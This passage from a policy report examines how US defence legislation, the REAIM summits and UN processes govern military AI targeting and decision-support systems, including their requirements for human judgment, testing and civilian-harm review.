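| Rules the Pentagon can't change alone | Many requirements in the law itself | The Pentagon keeps control of the details |

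The advocates did not get their first request. Basumallik and colleagues cite Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, who explains that "appropriate levels of human judgment" does not require a person to control each attack. Someone can assess an area and send in a weapon that acts alone. This loss matters less for decision support, because a person already approves each strike. The second request matters far more, but neither Kelly's bill nor the House section sets a minimum time for a review.

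The advocates had more success on related subjects. The Senate text would bar AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon. It would also ban using AI to monitor, track or profile people in the United States, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026). Anthropic had failed to keep a limit on surveillance in its contract, and a Republican-led committee included one in its bill a few months later. Liang finds the committee's surveillance wording less specific than other Democratic proposals.

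The drafts then went through an unusually limited process. The House passed its bill by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July, but a Senate vote of 50 to 46 failed to bring the committee's bill to the floor, according to POGO, a government watchdog. The negotiators therefore worked from a Senate text that only a committee had approved. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiators' agreed version, which was not yet law, on 8 December 2026. That version replaced both drafts and may differ from them on any point in the table.

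The agreed text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), includes a repository of test facilities and regional test hubs, which the House subcommittee proposed in May. These provisions could help with the shortage of places to test AI, but they do not require anyone to use the facilities or hubs before a strike.

### The summits on responsible military AI

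American law does not bind the other countries that use such software, and NATO now has its own version of Maven. The Netherlands and South Korea started a series of international summits on responsible AI in the military domain, known as REAIM. Officers, engineers, lawyers, academics and campaigners attend sessions together, and governments decide at the end whether to endorse a non-binding text.

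| Summit | Governments endorsing the text | United States | China |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The Hague, February 2023 | About 60 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, September 2024 | About 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, Spain, February 2026 | 35 of 85 attending | No | No |

The Seoul text calls for staff to be able to understand, explain and trace what an AI system produces. A separate declaration that the United States launched at the Hague summit is more relevant to a headquarters. It covers decision support as well as weapons, and commits governments to train the people who use or approve a system to know its limits and resist automation bias. But a government could meet that commitment with a one-hour briefing, and no outside body would check.

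The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said the governments at A Coruña faced a prisoner's dilemma, in which each would like responsible limits but fears that an adversary won't adopt them. That fear explains the reluctance to limit the speed of targeting. It is a much weaker reason to avoid testing or record-keeping, because a force that knows where its detector fails wastes fewer missiles whatever its enemy does.

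The Netherlands also set up the Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, an expert body for which Dorsey wrote the note on proportionality. The commission's 2025 report, *Responsible by Design*, argues for building legal and ethical requirements into a system from the start and keeping them throughout its working life. For decision support, that would mean agreeing with lawyers on how a casualty estimate may be used before an engineer decides where to put it on the screen. The commission can only advise, but a defence ministry can use its report as a starting point for writing such a requirement into a contract.

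### Two tracks at the United Nations

Diplomats discuss autonomous weapons in a group of governmental experts under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. The group works by consensus, so one state can block a result. Its mandate does not cover most AI decision support.

The General Assembly opened a second track in December 2024 with a resolution on other military uses of AI. The resolution affirmed that international law applies at every stage of a system's life, and asked the secretary-general to gather views from governments, the Red Cross, campaigners, scientists and industry. Russia and North Korea voted against it. Informal exchanges in Geneva followed in 2026. The second track suits decision support better than the first, and an engineer or a victims' group can submit evidence there without a security clearance. But the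 resolution does not require any army to change anything, and governments are unlikely to describe in an open meeting how their targeting software fails.

Allies could make these meetings more useful by agreeing on a common form for unclassified fault reports. For example, a Dutch officer whose system confused ambulances with missile carriers could then warn an American counterpart.

### Too slow, too close to vendors, closed to civilians

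The General Assembly has spent two years on its wider military track without producing a binding rule. During about 16 months of that period, the number of people using Maven grew about fivefold. National law is only somewhat faster, and still slow compared with the war with Iran, which lasted 38 days. If the House's section became law in December 2026, the policy it requires would be due a year later.

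This is a good reason not to let such bodies set error rates or approve models. But some rules, such as a requirement that staff keep logs, will make as much sense for the next model as for the present one. In Air & Space Forces Magazine, Bill Bender, a retired general and former chief information officer of the US Air Force, sees a need for oversight but worries that lawmakers will loosen restrictions too late as the technology improves. One answer, from Basumallik and colleagues, is to let detailed rules expire after one or two years so that Congress has to reconsider them.

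Vendors' influence is most worrying in the working group, which, according to its public description, includes companies and officials but nobody who tests the products independently. Excluding the companies would be worse, because they know things about their models that no official does. The Pentagon could invite the test office and a civilian-harm specialist, and publish the agenda even if the discussion stays secret. Legislators hear from both vendors and their critics, and legislators' votes are public.

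The hardest objection to answer is that a mandate from American voters gives no voice to the people under the strikes, such as a family in Minab. Campaigners speak for such families at the summits and in Geneva, and Kelly's bill would restore a Pentagon office for civilian harm, but neither is the same as hearing from the families themselves. Survivors can't advise on a detector's threshold, but they know what a building was used for on the day of the strike, and any of these bodies could require investigators to ask them.
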